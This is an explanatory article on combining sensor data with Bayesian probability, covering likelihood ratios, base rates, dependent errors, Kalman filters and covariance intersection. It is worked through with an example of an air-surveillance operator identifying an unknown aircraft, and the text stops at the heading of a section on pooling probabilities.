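# Combining sensor data, Bayesian probability estimates and human judgement

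## The problem and its basic concepts

Sensor fusion combines data from several imperfect sources into one estimate that is less uncertain than an estimate from any single source. A car's navigation system fuses satellite fixes with motion sensor data, and an air-defence centre fuses radar tracks, radio signals and reports from other units. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, specifies how much each new piece of data should change the estimate. In many such systems, a person reads the estimate and decides what to do, often using evidence that the computer lacks.

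An air-surveillance operator sees an unidentified aircraft on a radar display. It could be an enemy, a friendly aircraft coming home late, or an airliner off its route. One in 50 such contacts is hostile. The radar gives position and speed but not allegiance, so the console sends the aircraft a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft carry equipment to answer. No answer comes back, and the operator has to judge how probable it now is that the aircraft is hostile. This example uses real equipment but illustrative numbers.

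### State, sensor model and decision rule

In the university course notes *Multi Sensor Data Fusion*, Durrant-Whyte (2001) breaks every fusion problem into three parts: an unknown state of the world, a model of what each sensor reports in each state, and a rule that turns the reports into a decision. For the aircraft, the state has two values, hostile and not hostile. This is a simplification, because "not hostile" covers both friends and neutrals, and a neutral may have no equipment to answer with.

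The sensor model lists, for each possible state, the probability of each report. An engineer builds the model by working out what the sensor would report in a given state, and an operator uses it to judge how well each state accounts for the report received. The name of a report can be misleading. In one of Durrant-Whyte's examples, a sensor looks for two types of target. When either type is present, the sensor reports "type 1" 45% of the time, "type 2" 45% of the time and nothing 10% of the time. When no target is present, it reports each type 10% of the time. A report of "type 1" is therefore good evidence that there is a target, but no evidence of which type it is.

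The decision rule takes the reports and returns a conclusion or an action, such as sending a fighter to look. It has to include the sensor model, prior beliefs about the world, and the consequences of being wrong. *Who Goes There* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), a report to Congress on friendly fire, distinguishes between mistaking a friend or neutral for an enemy and mistaking an enemy for a friend or neutral. These errors are rarely equally harmful, so commanders who agree on the probability that a target is an enemy can still be right to act differently.

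Fusion engineers usually place human judgement at the higher levels of their process. The standard scheme came from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research committee. In *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, 2004), level 0 estimates signals, level 1 individual objects, level 2 the relations among objects and level 3 the consequences for one's own side. Llinas and colleagues add that automation is hardest at the higher levels, which require reasoning. Durrant-Whyte assigns levels 1 and 2 to numerical methods and puts human judgement, decisions and operators' reports at levels 3 and 4, though he calls the division somewhat arbitrary. Other researchers had proposed a separate level 5 for the user, which Llinas and colleagues left out because it had not yet come into common use. *Data fusion information group (DFIG) model meets AI+ML*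 (Blasch, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) includes it, along with a level 6 for the mission.

A person is involved because they may know things that no sensor reports. Blasch (2015), in *One decade of the Data Fusion Information Group (DFIG) model*, notes that interpretation needs context that the data do not contain. The person may also have to answer for the decision.

However, a person's knowledge can also be used below the top level of the scheme. For example, an operator who has just heard that a damaged friendly aircraft is returning home has evidence about the identity of the contact, which is a level 1 question. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, by Stroscher and Schneider, describes a prototype that works at this level. It fuses local and remote data about an airborne object, then offers the operator a recommendation with an explanation.

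### The first update

The base rate, or prior, is the probability of a hypothesis before anyone considers the evidence at hand. For the unidentified aircraft, it is 1 in 50, or 2%.

The query is used to detect a condition, being hostile, and a failure to answer is the signal. The hit rate is how often the signal appears when the condition is present, which is 95% here because 95% of hostile aircraft fail to answer. The false-alarm rate is how often the signal appears when the condition is absent, which is 10% here because 10% of other aircraft fail to answer.

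Hostile aircraft may answer an IFF ("identification, friend or foe") query, and friendly aircraft may fail to. In the Mark XII, the American system that *Who Goes There* covers, an interrogator sends an encrypted query and a transponder on the aircraft returns a string of pulses. An enemy can try to record valid replies or guess them. Friendly transponders break, and pilots turn them off. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a later chapter of the same report, cites experienced pilots who switched off their transponders on entering enemy airspace during the Vietnam War. They feared that a query, even a friendly one, would trigger a reply and give them away.

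The false-alarm rate therefore depends on who is flying that day as well as on the electronics. Suppose that 5% of the non-hostile contacts are neutrals who cannot answer, and that 5% of the friends fail to answer. Together they account for roughly the 10% false-alarm rate. If the share of neutrals doubles, the rate rises to about 14.5% without any change in the equipment.

The likelihood ratio compares the two rates. It is the number of times more probable the signal is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

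likelihood ratio = 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5

*Who Goes There* warns that a missing reply is not "positive evidence" of an enemy, since a query system can only identify friends. It is right that a missing reply doesn't prove an aircraft is hostile, but a missing reply is still weaker evidence of this, because it is 9.5 times as common among hostile aircraft as among the rest.

To apply the ratio, one first turns the base rate into odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 2% gives odds of 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. Bayes' rule in its usual form states that

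P(hostile | silent) = P(silent | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(silent)

where the bar means "given". The same formula holds for "not hostile". Dividing one by the other cancels P(silent), which leaves something simpler:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1/49) × 9.5 ≈ 0.194

The posterior is the probability after taking the evidence into account. Odds of 0.194 correspond to a probability of 0.194/1.194, or 16%. The silence has raised the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 2% to 16%.

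Counting aircraft leads to the same place, and many people find it easier to follow. Here are 1,000 contacts of this kind:

| | No answer | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Not hostile | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

Of the 117 aircraft that stay silent, 19 are hostile, and 19/117 is again 16%. In the other column, only 1 of the 883 aircraft that answer is hostile, so a reply nearly settles whether an aircraft is hostile, which silence does not.

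The 16% is only as accurate as the three numbers used to calculate it. With the extra neutrals, for instance, the likelihood ratio falls to about 6.6 and the posterior to 12%. An operator can detect such an error only by comparing the probabilities stated for many aircraft with what those aircraft turned out to be.

### Why most of the alarms are false

Suppose the console sounds an alarm whenever a contact fails to answer. Of every 117 alarms, 98 (84%) are false, even though the detector is decent. It catches 19 out of 20 hostile aircraft and stays quiet for nine in ten of the others. Most alarms are false because the others outnumber the hostile aircraft by 49 to 1, so 10% of the others is still more aircraft than 95% of the hostile ones.

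The false-alarm rate (10%) and the share of alarms that are false (84%) are easy to mix up. The false-alarm rate describes the detector among non-hostile aircraft. The share of false alarms also depends on the base rate, and it changes a great deal when the same detector moves to a different sky:

| Base rate of hostile aircraft | Probability of hostile after no answer | False alarms per true alarm |
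|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 0.9 |
| 1 in 50 | 16% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 105 |

*Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* considers the wars that the United States expected to fight after the Cold War, with overwhelming superiority in the air. It argues that almost any unidentified aircraft picked at random would then be friendly, so a failure to answer an identification query would probably not justify firing. According to the chapter, the armed services agreed that no single measurement would be enough to identify an enemy and that they would need a composite picture from many sources.

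When hostile aircraft are rare, nearly all the room for improving the query system is in reducing false alarms. Raising the hit rate from 95% to 100% moves the posterior after silence only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% moves it to 49%. But designers often have to accept more misses to get fewer false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...*, a paper on operators who work with automated alerts, notes that hazards have a low base rate in many real settings, and that this increases false alarms further if the designer also wants few misses.

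Commanders can also change the base rate itself. Air forces have long reserved strips of airspace for surface-to-air missiles and kept their own aircraft out of them, apart from corridors that they move frequently. Inside such a strip the missile crew can treat any intruder as hostile, even without better sensors, because friendly aircraft are supposed to be elsewhere. But in the Persian Gulf War aircraft violated the US Army's air-defence areas numerous times, and the chapter attributes the absence of ground-to-air attacks on friendly aircraft to a standing order that kept the Patriot missile batteries from firing at aircraft. A crew that had trusted the nominal base rate might have shot some of them down.

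The 1 in 50 also depends on what counts as a contact "of this kind". *Who Goes There* describes how troops first assume that a unit approaching from the rear is friendly and one approaching from enemy-held ground is hostile. Similarly, an operator tracking aircraft can use a base rate for contacts from a given direction. This is sound practice as long as the operator does not also count the direction as new evidence, because the base rate already includes it.

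### Conditional independence

When a second sensor reports, the operator needs to know how its signal relates to the first. The two signals are conditionally independent if someone who already knows the truth about the aircraft could not use one signal to help predict the other.

Conditionally independent sources can still be related overall. Suppose a radar recognises the type of engine from the way its spinning blades shift the frequency of the echo. Across all contacts, an enemy-type engine and a failure to answer will tend to occur together, because hostile aircraft produce both more often. Durrant-Whyte points out that there would be little point in fusing two entirely unrelated sources, since their common dependence on the state makes them informative. Conditional independence requires only that the two signals be unrelated within each group. Among friendly aircraft alone, a broken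 transponder presumably does not make an enemy-type engine more likely if the aircraft are all similar and equally well maintained. If the same holds among hostile aircraft, the operator can use the 16% as the new prior and multiply its odds by the likelihood ratio of the engine signal, as before.

The second source of evidence could instead be a voice call on the radio, which the aircraft also does not answer. An electrical failure can silence the transponder and the radio together. A friendly aircraft that has not answered the query is therefore more likely than other friendly aircraft to miss the voice call too, so the second silence adds less evidence than its own hit rate and false-alarm rate suggest. Durrant-Whyte regards conditional independence as generally a reasonable assumption for sensors, with exceptions, particularly where the act of sensing disturbs the thing sensed. A pilot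 who switches off a transponder for fear of being queried comes close to that case.

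## Combining independent sources into one probability

The unanswered query raised the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 2% to 16%. The operator has two more sources: a radar track that shows how the aircraft is flying, and a receiver that picks up its radio emissions. If all three are conditionally independent, the operator can combine them in five steps:

1. List the hypotheses, including "none of these".
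2. Choose the population of contacts that supplies the base rate.
3. Measure how often each sensor gives each report under each hypothesis.
4. Add the logarithms of the likelihood ratios to the log-odds of the base rate.
5. Convert the total back into a probability.

The first three steps require data and judgement, and the last two are arithmetic, so any mistake in the first three carries through to the answer.

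### The three signals together

The track shows the aircraft flying low and fast towards a defended area. In this example, 60% of hostile aircraft fly such a profile and 15% of the others do, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The receiver then matches the aircraft's emissions to a radar that the enemy uses. It finds such a match for 50% of hostile aircraft and 5% of the others, a ratio of 10. Multiplying the prior odds by all three ratios gives

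posterior odds = (1/49) × 9.5 × 4 × 10 ≈ 7.76

which is a probability of 7.76/8.76, or 89%.

The same sum is easier to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each signal adds a fixed amount to a running total. With natural logarithms:

| | Likelihood ratio | Amount added | Log-odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | | −3.89 | 2% |
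| No answer to the query | 9.5 | +2.25 | −1.64 | 16% |
| Flight profile | 4 | +1.39 | −0.25 | 44% |
| Radio emissions | 10 | +2.30 | 2.05 | 89% |

Log-odds L convert back to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Log-odds of 2.05 again give 89%, and log-odds of zero give 50%.

How much a signal changes a probability depends on what the probability was beforehand. Here the flight profile raises it from 16% to 44%, but if the profile had come first, the rise would have been only from 2% to 7.5%. In log-odds the profile adds 1.39 in both cases, so the order of the signals doesn't affect the total. A computer can therefore keep the total and discard the old reports, since, as Durrant-Whyte points out, the current posterior contains a complete summary of the past evidence.

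The absence of a signal is also evidence. If the receiver had listened to the aircraft and found no match, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.50/0.95, or 0.53, which would have subtracted 0.64 from the log-odds and lowered the probability from 44% to 29%. A receiver that was switched off or out of range does not change the probability. An operator who adds up only the alarms will overestimate the threat, because the total can then only rise.

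### A missing hypothesis

Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the listed hypotheses. If the true hypothesis is not listed, most of its share goes to the listed one that best fits the evidence.

Suppose 1 contact in 200 is a new type of allied drone that nobody has told the operator about. It has no transponder, flies low and fast 80% of the time, and carries a transmitter that the receiver mistakes for the enemy's 60% of the time. If the calculation treats the drone as a separate possibility, the three signals give a 65% probability that the aircraft is hostile and a 27% probability that it is a drone. If drones are counted only as "not hostile", they are too rare to change the average false-alarm rates much, and the calculation still gives an 87% probability that the aircraft is hostile.

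Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes a military identification system built by Airbus, whose classes must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Its list of aircraft types runs from fighters to gliders and balloons, and ends with "other air target" to cover any type not listed.

Nobody can measure how sensors respond to something nobody has thought of, so the error rates for a "none of these" class have to be guessed. One workable choice is to give the class a small base rate and assume it would produce each signal half the time. With a base rate of 1%, the three signals raise its probability to 16%, and "hostile" ends at 74%. The exact figures mean little because they depend on those guesses, but a sixteenfold rise is a good reason to look for an explanation that isn't on the list.

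### A base rate from the wrong population

Bodenmüller's system calls its prior the "force mix ratio" and ties it to the area of interest. The base rate still matters a great deal with three signals, whose ratios multiply to 380:

| Base rate of hostile aircraft | Probability after all three signals |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98% |
| 1 in 50 | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28% |

Even with three good sensors, an operator who takes the 1 in 50 prior from a sector near the front and uses it far to the rear could therefore report 89% when the right figure is 28%.

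Record-keeping can cause the same error even when the place stays the same. Controllers send fighters to inspect contacts that look suspicious. If the 1 in 50 comes from a log of those inspections, it is too high for contacts in general. If the figure covers all traffic but the console shows only aircraft without a flight plan, it is too low for the contacts the operator sees.

### Error rates measured under easier conditions

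A hit rate is of little use without a false-alarm rate. Morrison (2024) makes the same point about a fingerprint examiner's opinion that two prints match, in *A method to convert identification-inconclusive-exclusion to Bayes factors*.

The false-alarm rate is usually easier to estimate than the hit rate. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) explains that the false-alarm rate depends on the sensor's noise and threshold, whereas the hit rate depends on features of an event that nobody has seen yet. For example, an air force can test its receiver on its own aircraft every day but rarely on the enemy's.

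Chance can also strongly affect the results of small tests. If the receiver's 5% false-match rate comes from 2 false matches in 40 flights, one more false match would have cut the likelihood ratio from 10 to 6.7 and the final probability to 84%. One fewer would have doubled the ratio to 20 and raised the probability to 94%.

More testing won't help if the test conditions differ from those in use. Suppose engineers measured the 5% false-match rate on a range with few other transmitters, but in a crowded sky the receiver wrongly matches 15% of non-hostile aircraft. The likelihood ratio falls to 3.3 and the final probability to 72%. The console doesn't show the change, because the receiver still reports a match in the same way. Bodenmüller's system can hold separate probabilities for different circumstances, such as when an enemy is jamming the radar. That works if someone has measured the rates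 under jamming and someone notices that the jamming has begun.

Another approach is to estimate each sensor's error rates during use. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* (1997) describes a system that sorts its combined decisions into reliable and unreliable ones, then treats those decisions as the truth when it estimates the error rates. This avoids the need for a test range. However, if several sensors make the same mistake, the combined decision is wrong, and the system will raise its error estimate for the one sensor that was right.

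### More than two hypotheses

When there are more than two hypotheses, engineers describe each sensor with a confusion matrix, because a hit rate and a false-alarm rate are not enough. The matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each possible report. Each cell gives the probability of that report for that class, so every row adds up to 1. When the sensors report, the computer takes the column matching each sensor's report, multiplies these columns and the base rates together class by class, and divides each product by the sum of the products.

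For the unidentified aircraft, "not hostile" can be split into friends and neutrals. If the two groups differ only in how often they fail to answer, the calculation is:

| | Base rate | No answer | Flight profile | Emissions | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.020 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00570 | 89% |
| Friend | 0.931 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00035 | 5% |
| Neutral | 0.049 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00037 | 6% |

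The probability of "hostile" is still 89%, but the operator now knows that a neutral is about as likely as a friend, even though friends are 19 times as common.

A full matrix also lets sensors with different strengths complement each other. Durrant-Whyte's first sensor detects targets well but cannot tell type 1 from type 2. He adds a second sensor that is poor at detecting targets but good at telling the types apart, reporting the correct type 45% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. If the three states (type 1, type 2, no target) are equally probable at first, and the first sensor reports "type 1" while the second reports "type 2", the result is 69% for type 2 and 15% for each of the other states. Although this result favours type 2, the computer has still used the first sensor's report as evidence that a target is there.

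Assuming conditional independence keeps the probability tables small. Ten sensors with three possible reports each, and three hypotheses, need ten tables of nine numbers. Without the assumption, they need a single table of 177,147 numbers, one for every combination of reports under every hypothesis.

Bodenmüller's system uses two matrices for each source. The source probability matrix gives the probability of a report for each property that the sensor responds to, and the mapping matrix gives the probability of each property for each class. For a query system, the property is whether the aircraft carries a working transponder with the right code. Suppose that 96% of friends carry one, and that an aircraft with one fails to answer 1% of the time. Then

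P(silent | friend) = 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 1 ≈ 0.05

which is the 5% in the table. The benefit is that the first matrix describes the equipment and the second describes who carries it. If friendly crews begin switching off their transponders, only the mapping matrix needs to change.

The operator can also apply judgement to the sensor model rather than to the final answer. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and these broadcasts are easy to fake. Bodenmüller's system compares the broadcast with stored records and alerts the operator if they differ by enough. The operator can then exclude the broadcast or declare that the ship is faking it, in which case the system can switch to a different set of mapping values.

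Military restrictions prevented Bodenmüller from publishing error rates or test results. He reports that the identifications met military operators' expectations, but that is weaker evidence than a comparison with what the targets turned out to be.

The system includes image-recognition software, partly a neural network, that outputs a percentage for each type of target. Bodenmüller enters these percentages directly as likelihoods. But a neural network's percentages are normally posteriors, which already include the mix of targets in the training data. The likelihood ratio is the odds in the output divided by the odds in the training data. If the network gives "fighter" 80% and half of its training images were fighters, the ratio is 4. If only a fifth were, the ratio is 16. The 80% can be entered unchanged only if the classes were equally common in training.

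### Averaging measurements by precision

A radar range is a number rather than a category, so the evidence takes the form of a curve over all possible ranges. Suppose two radars measure the range to the aircraft, and their errors are independent and follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions around the true value. Call the measurements z₁ and z₂, and their variances σ₁² and σ₂². Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the likelihood of a true range x is

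−(x − z₁)²/(2σ₁²) − (x − z₂)²/(2σ₂²)

The logarithms add up, as they did for the three signals. The sum is a parabola in x, which means that the combined curve is Gaussian too. Its peak is where the slope is zero:

(z₁ − x)/σ₁² + (z₂ − x)/σ₂² = 0

The precision of a measurement is one divided by its variance, v = 1/σ². Solving for x gives

x = (v₁z₁ + v₂z₂)/(v₁ + v₂)

The best estimate is an average of the measurements, weighted by their precision. If the two radars have precisions v₁ and v₂, the result has precision v₁ + v₂, which is higher than that of either radar. A Gaussian prior enters the formula as one more measurement.

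*Do we always need a filter?* (2014) gives an example with variances of 400 and 100. If these are in square metres, the standard deviations are 20 m and 10 m. The precisions are 0.0025 and 0.01, so the weights are 20% and 80%. If the worse radar gives a range of 12,050 m and the better one 12,000 m, the combined estimate is 12,010 m. Its variance is 1/0.0125 = 80, so its standard deviation is about 9 m.

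In *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017) call using only the better of two radars reasonable but not optimal, because even the worse one supplies some information. The gain from combining them can be small, though. With Gaussian errors, the combined estimate is closer to the truth than the worse radar's estimate in roughly three cases out of four, but closer than the better radar's in only about 58% of cases.

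Pei and colleagues also derive the formula by finding the weighted average with the smallest variance, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian. They do assume that the errors are uncorrelated and that neither device has a systematic error, or bias. *Do we always need a filter?* argues that in practice it is rare for both estimates to be unbiased. If the better radar reads 30 m too far because someone set it up badly, the combined estimate will be 24 m too far on average, while its stated standard deviation is still 9 m. The variance describes only the scatter of a radar's readings, so a radar with little scatter gets a large weight even if it is biased.

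### The Kalman filter

The aircraft is moving, so an old estimate of its range soon goes out of date. To use it, the computer needs a description of how the state changes over time, which Li (2026) calls a system model in *State Estimation*. His example is an object that was in Shanghai an hour ago. If it is an aeroplane, it is now somewhere in east Asia, and if it has been heading west, it is somewhere around Wuhan. This estimate is much better than a guess, even without a new measurement.

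The Kalman filter, which Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, introduced, alternates between such a prediction and the precision-weighted average. One cycle for the aircraft goes as follows:

- **Predict.** The last estimate was 12,010 m with a variance of 80. The aircraft is approaching at about 200 m/s, so two seconds later the predicted range is 11,610 m. The speed is not exactly known and the pilot may have turned slightly, so the filter adds a variance of, say, 220. The prediction has a variance of 300.
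- **Update.** The better radar now measures 11,650 m with a variance of 100. The weight on the new measurement, called the Kalman gain, is 300/(300 + 100) = 0.75. The filter moves the prediction by 75% of the 40 m difference, to 11,640 m. The new variance is (1 − 0.75) × 300 = 75.

The filter then repeats the cycle with the next measurement. It doesn't need the earlier ones because, as Pei and colleagues show for a fixed quantity, combining estimates one at a time gives the same result as combining them all at once.

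A real tracker estimates position and speed together, and replaces the variance with a matrix that also records how errors in the two are correlated. This lets it estimate quantities that no sensor measures. In one of Li's examples, a satellite receiver in a car measures only position, but the filter can infer which way the car is pointing from how the position changes.

The variance added in the prediction step reflects the engineer's judgement of how unpredictable the aircraft is. If the engineer leaves it out, the filter's estimated variance shrinks with every measurement and the filter gives each new one less weight, about 9% by the tenth update in this example. If the pilot then turned sharply, the estimated track would carry on almost straight while the radar showed the aircraft somewhere else. If the engineer adds too much variance, the filter follows every random error in the measurements.

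### Sensors that send only yes or no

Many sensors report only a decision, often to save battery power or radio bandwidth. *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) derived the best rule for combining these decisions when the sensors' settings are already fixed. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) presents the rule as a weighted sum of the votes, rather than a simple count, which the computer compares with a threshold. The weights depend on each sensor's false-alarm rate and miss rate (one minus the hit rate).

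The rule is the log-odds sum again. For a sensor with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, a "yes" adds ln(h/f) and a "no" adds ln((1−h)/(1−f)), which is negative for any useful sensor. The three signals in the aircraft example have these weights:

| | Signal present | Signal absent |
|---|---|---|
| No answer to the query | +2.25 | −2.89 |
| Flight profile | +1.39 | −0.75 |
| Radio emissions | +2.30 | −0.64 |

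When two of the three signals are present, the probability that the aircraft is hostile depends heavily on which two. It is 48% if only the flight profile is absent and 29% if only the emissions are absent. If the aircraft answers the query but shows the other two signals, the probability is 4%, because hostile aircraft rarely give a valid answer. A simple majority vote would call the aircraft hostile in all three cases.

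Counting votes is the best rule when the sensors are identical. Viswanathan and Varshney show that the weighted sum then reduces to "at least k out of n". The base rate helps to set k. Suppose three sensors each have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 1 contact in 10 is hostile, two votes out of three raise the probability that a contact is hostile to 61%. If only 1 in 50 is hostile, two votes raise it to 22%, and all three are needed to pass 50%.

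The rule is also used outside the military. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) uses it to combine several detectors of sepsis in newborn babies, with the log-odds of sepsis as the first term of the sum. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that the rule requires the sensors' error rates, the prior probabilities and the penalties assigned to mistakes. If the priors and penalties are unknown, the designer can instead fix an acceptable overall false-alarm rate and maximise the hit rate within it. The votes must also be conditionally independent; otherwise, the rule needs extra terms.

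Transmission errors weaken a vote. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a link flips a fraction e of the votes at random, a hit or false-alarm rate r becomes e + (1 − 2e)r. If the link from the emissions receiver flips 5% of its votes, the receiver's effective hit rate stays at 50%, but its false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.5%. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" falls from 10 to 5.3, and the final probability falls from 89% to 80%. This small amount of noise has a large effect because the original false-alarm rate was so low.

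Even over a perfect link, a yes-or-no report loses information. Suppose the receiver can distinguish strong matches from weak ones. Hostile aircraft produce a strong match 30% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, while other aircraft do so 1% and 4% of the time. These add up to the familiar 50% and 5%. A strong match has a likelihood ratio of 30 and would bring the final probability to 96%, while a weak match has a ratio of 5 and would bring it to 80%. If the receiver sends only "yes", the operator gets 89% in both cases. The Chair–Varshney rule makes the best use of the yes-or-no reports, but, as Abdelkader and colleagues stress, it is still not as good as a detector that uses the original signals.

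Designers can recover some of the loss by having the receiver send a few bits instead of one, so that it can report "strong" or "weak". They can also let a sensor send nothing when its evidence is close to neutral, which Abdelkader and colleagues say saves energy with little loss of accuracy. The computer then has to distinguish sensors with inconclusive evidence from those that have broken down.

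## Combining sources that share errors or disagree

The 89% figure for the unidentified aircraft assumes that the three signals are conditionally independent. Suppose instead that the receiver uses the radar track to match radio emissions to aircraft. If the tracker confuses an airliner with a fast, low-flying aircraft nearby, that one error causes two of the signals, because the airliner appears to fly the suspicious profile and the receiver assigns it the other aircraft's emissions.

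Say that among non-hostile aircraft that show the suspicious profile, the receiver finds a match 25% of the time, not 5%. Among hostile aircraft the rate is still 50%. Once the operator has seen the profile, the match has a likelihood ratio of only 0.50/0.25 = 2 instead of 10, and

posterior odds = (1/49) × 9.5 × 4 × 2 ≈ 1.55

which is a probability of 61%. In every 100,000 contacts, 570 hostile aircraft show all three signals, as before, but the number of other aircraft that do so rises from about 74 to 368.

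Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the problem, because the receiver's overall false-match rate is still 5% if it wrongly matches only 1.5% of the non-hostile aircraft that fly normally. An engineer has to count how often the two false signals occur together.

Dependence can also make evidence stronger. With these figures, a match on an aircraft flying normally has a ratio of 34, because false matches on such aircraft are rare. An unanswered query and a match without the profile now give 76%, compared with 48% in the calculation that assumed independence.

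### Where shared errors come from

Sources often share an input. Two stations may rely on the same clock or map, and two image-recognition programs trained on the same photographs may misread the same aircraft. A radiologist and an algorithm that read the same scan are in a similar position. Adding more such sources helps less and less. If n measurements each have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average has variance

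σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each measurement has a variance of 100 and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, averaging two measurements reduces the variance to 75, compared with 50 if the errors were independent. Averaging more measurements cannot reduce it below 50.

Sensors with nothing in common can still contribute to the same error if the computer assigns their signals to the wrong object. When two aircraft cross paths, a tracker may swap their labels. The system then attributes earlier information about one aircraft, such as a valid reply to a query, to the other, and can assign later signals to the wrong aircraft as well.

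Reports can also circulate in a network and be counted more than once. Suppose the operator, whose only evidence so far is the unanswered query, tells a neighbouring centre that the aircraft is 16% likely to be hostile. The centre has no evidence of its own, but it passes the report on under its own name, and the report comes back to the operator. If the operator's computer treats it as new evidence and applies the ratio of 9.5 again, the probability rises to 65%. After a second round trip it is 95%. People make similar mistakes when they weigh overlapping reports themselves.

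One way to avoid counting the same measurement twice is to attach to every report a list of the measurements behind it, so that the receiving computer can discard repeats. This takes bandwidth, and it works only if every unit in the network keeps the list intact.

### Raw measurements or finished estimates

A network can send all its raw measurements to one computer, or each station can work out its own estimate and send only that. A computer that has the raw measurements can identify which ones overlap and allow for shared errors before combining them. But it needs a fast link to every sensor and a model of each one, and if it fails, everyone loses the combined estimate.

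In *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues give several reasons for sending finished probability distributions instead. A distribution has the same form whatever equipment produced it, so very different sensors can contribute, and the raw data can stay private. The drawback is that recovering the answer that all the data would have given generally also requires knowing the stations' priors, their likelihoods and any dependence between them.

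A shared prior is the easiest of these to deal with. Dezert, in *Optimal Bayesian Fusion of Multiple Unreliable Classifiers*, derives a rule that multiplies the stations' posteriors and divides out the extra copies of the prior. For two stations and two hypotheses it becomes

combined odds = odds from A × odds from B / prior odds

Suppose station A has only the unanswered query and reports 16%, while station B has only the flight profile and reports 7.5%. Both started from the base rate of 2%. The rule gives 44%, the same result as combining both pieces of evidence at one station. Without the division, the calculation would count the rarity of hostile aircraft twice and give 1.6%, which is below the base rate even though both stations found evidence that the aircraft is hostile. Dezert's derivation assumes that the sources do not communicate with each other, so it does not cover reports that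 have circulated among them.

If two stations track the same aircraft, each running the earlier Kalman filter with its own radar, a turn throws off both predictions in the same direction, so the stations share some error. After the next measurement, each station's estimate has a variance of 75. Averaging the two estimates as if they were independent gives a stated variance of 37.5, but the true variance is about 44, even if the stations' errors were independent before the turn. A single computer using both radars' raw measurements would reduce the variance to about 42 and calculate it correctly.

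### Modelling the shared cause

If engineers know what causes the shared error, they can put it into the calculation. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and a table that gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. For the aircraft, the engineer adds one more unknown, which is whether the track is sound:

| | Track sound | Track wrong |
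|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts | 95% | 5% |
| Suspicious profile, if hostile | 58% | 90% |
| Suspicious profile, if not hostile | 11% | 90% |
| Emissions match, if hostile | 48% | 81% |
| Emissions match, if not hostile | 1% | 81% |

A wrong track describes some other object, so the figures in the last column are the same whether or not this aircraft is hostile. Apart from rounding, the table reproduces all the error rates so far, including the 25%. The two signals are conditionally independent within each column, so the computer can multiply their probabilities as before and then average over the columns, which again gives 61%.

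The network also gives a 45% probability that the track is wrong, so the operator knows what to check next. If a second radar confirms the track, the probability that the aircraft is hostile rises to 98%. If the track turns out to be wrong, the profile and the match no longer count as evidence, and the probability goes back to 16%.

All this requires someone to find out how often tracks go wrong and what the sensors report when they do. The tables also grow quickly, since a signal with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows. The network can account only for the shared errors its designers thought of.

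### Covariance intersection

Often nobody knows how strongly the errors are correlated. Covariance intersection, which Jeffrey Uhlmann developed in the 1990s, combines two estimates in a way that is safe for any correlation. Call the estimates a and b and their covariance matrices A and B. The combined estimate x and its covariance matrix P are

P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

x = P(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b)

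The computer sets the weight ω between 0 and 1 to make P as small as possible, for example by minimising the total variance. The usual formula for independent errors is the same without the weights, so it adds the full precision of both estimates.

Suppose two radars see the aircraft from directions at right angles, so that one is better at fixing its position from west to east and the other from south to north:

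| | East (m) | Variance | North (m) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar A | 12,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 400 |
| Radar B | 12,050 | 400 | 5,020 | 100 |
| Combined as independent | 12,010 | 80 | 5,016 | 80 |
| Covariance intersection | 12,010 | 160 | 5,016 | 160 |

Here the best ω is one half. Both methods put the aircraft in the same place, but covariance intersection gives twice the variance. If the two radars' eastward errors were perfectly correlated, the true variance of the 12,010 m estimate would be 144, which is below covariance intersection's 160 but above the other method's 80.

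The method also makes circulating reports harmless. If an estimate comes back and the computer combines it with itself, then a = b and A = B, so the formulas give the original estimate and variance.

The network gives up accuracy it could have had. If the radars' errors really are independent, the true variance is 80 but the operator sees 160. With a single quantity, covariance intersection keeps the better estimate, so for the two range measurements with variances of 400 and 100 it gives 100, while the formula for independent errors gives 80. It also does not protect against a radar that is biased or reports too small a variance.

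### Pooling probabilities

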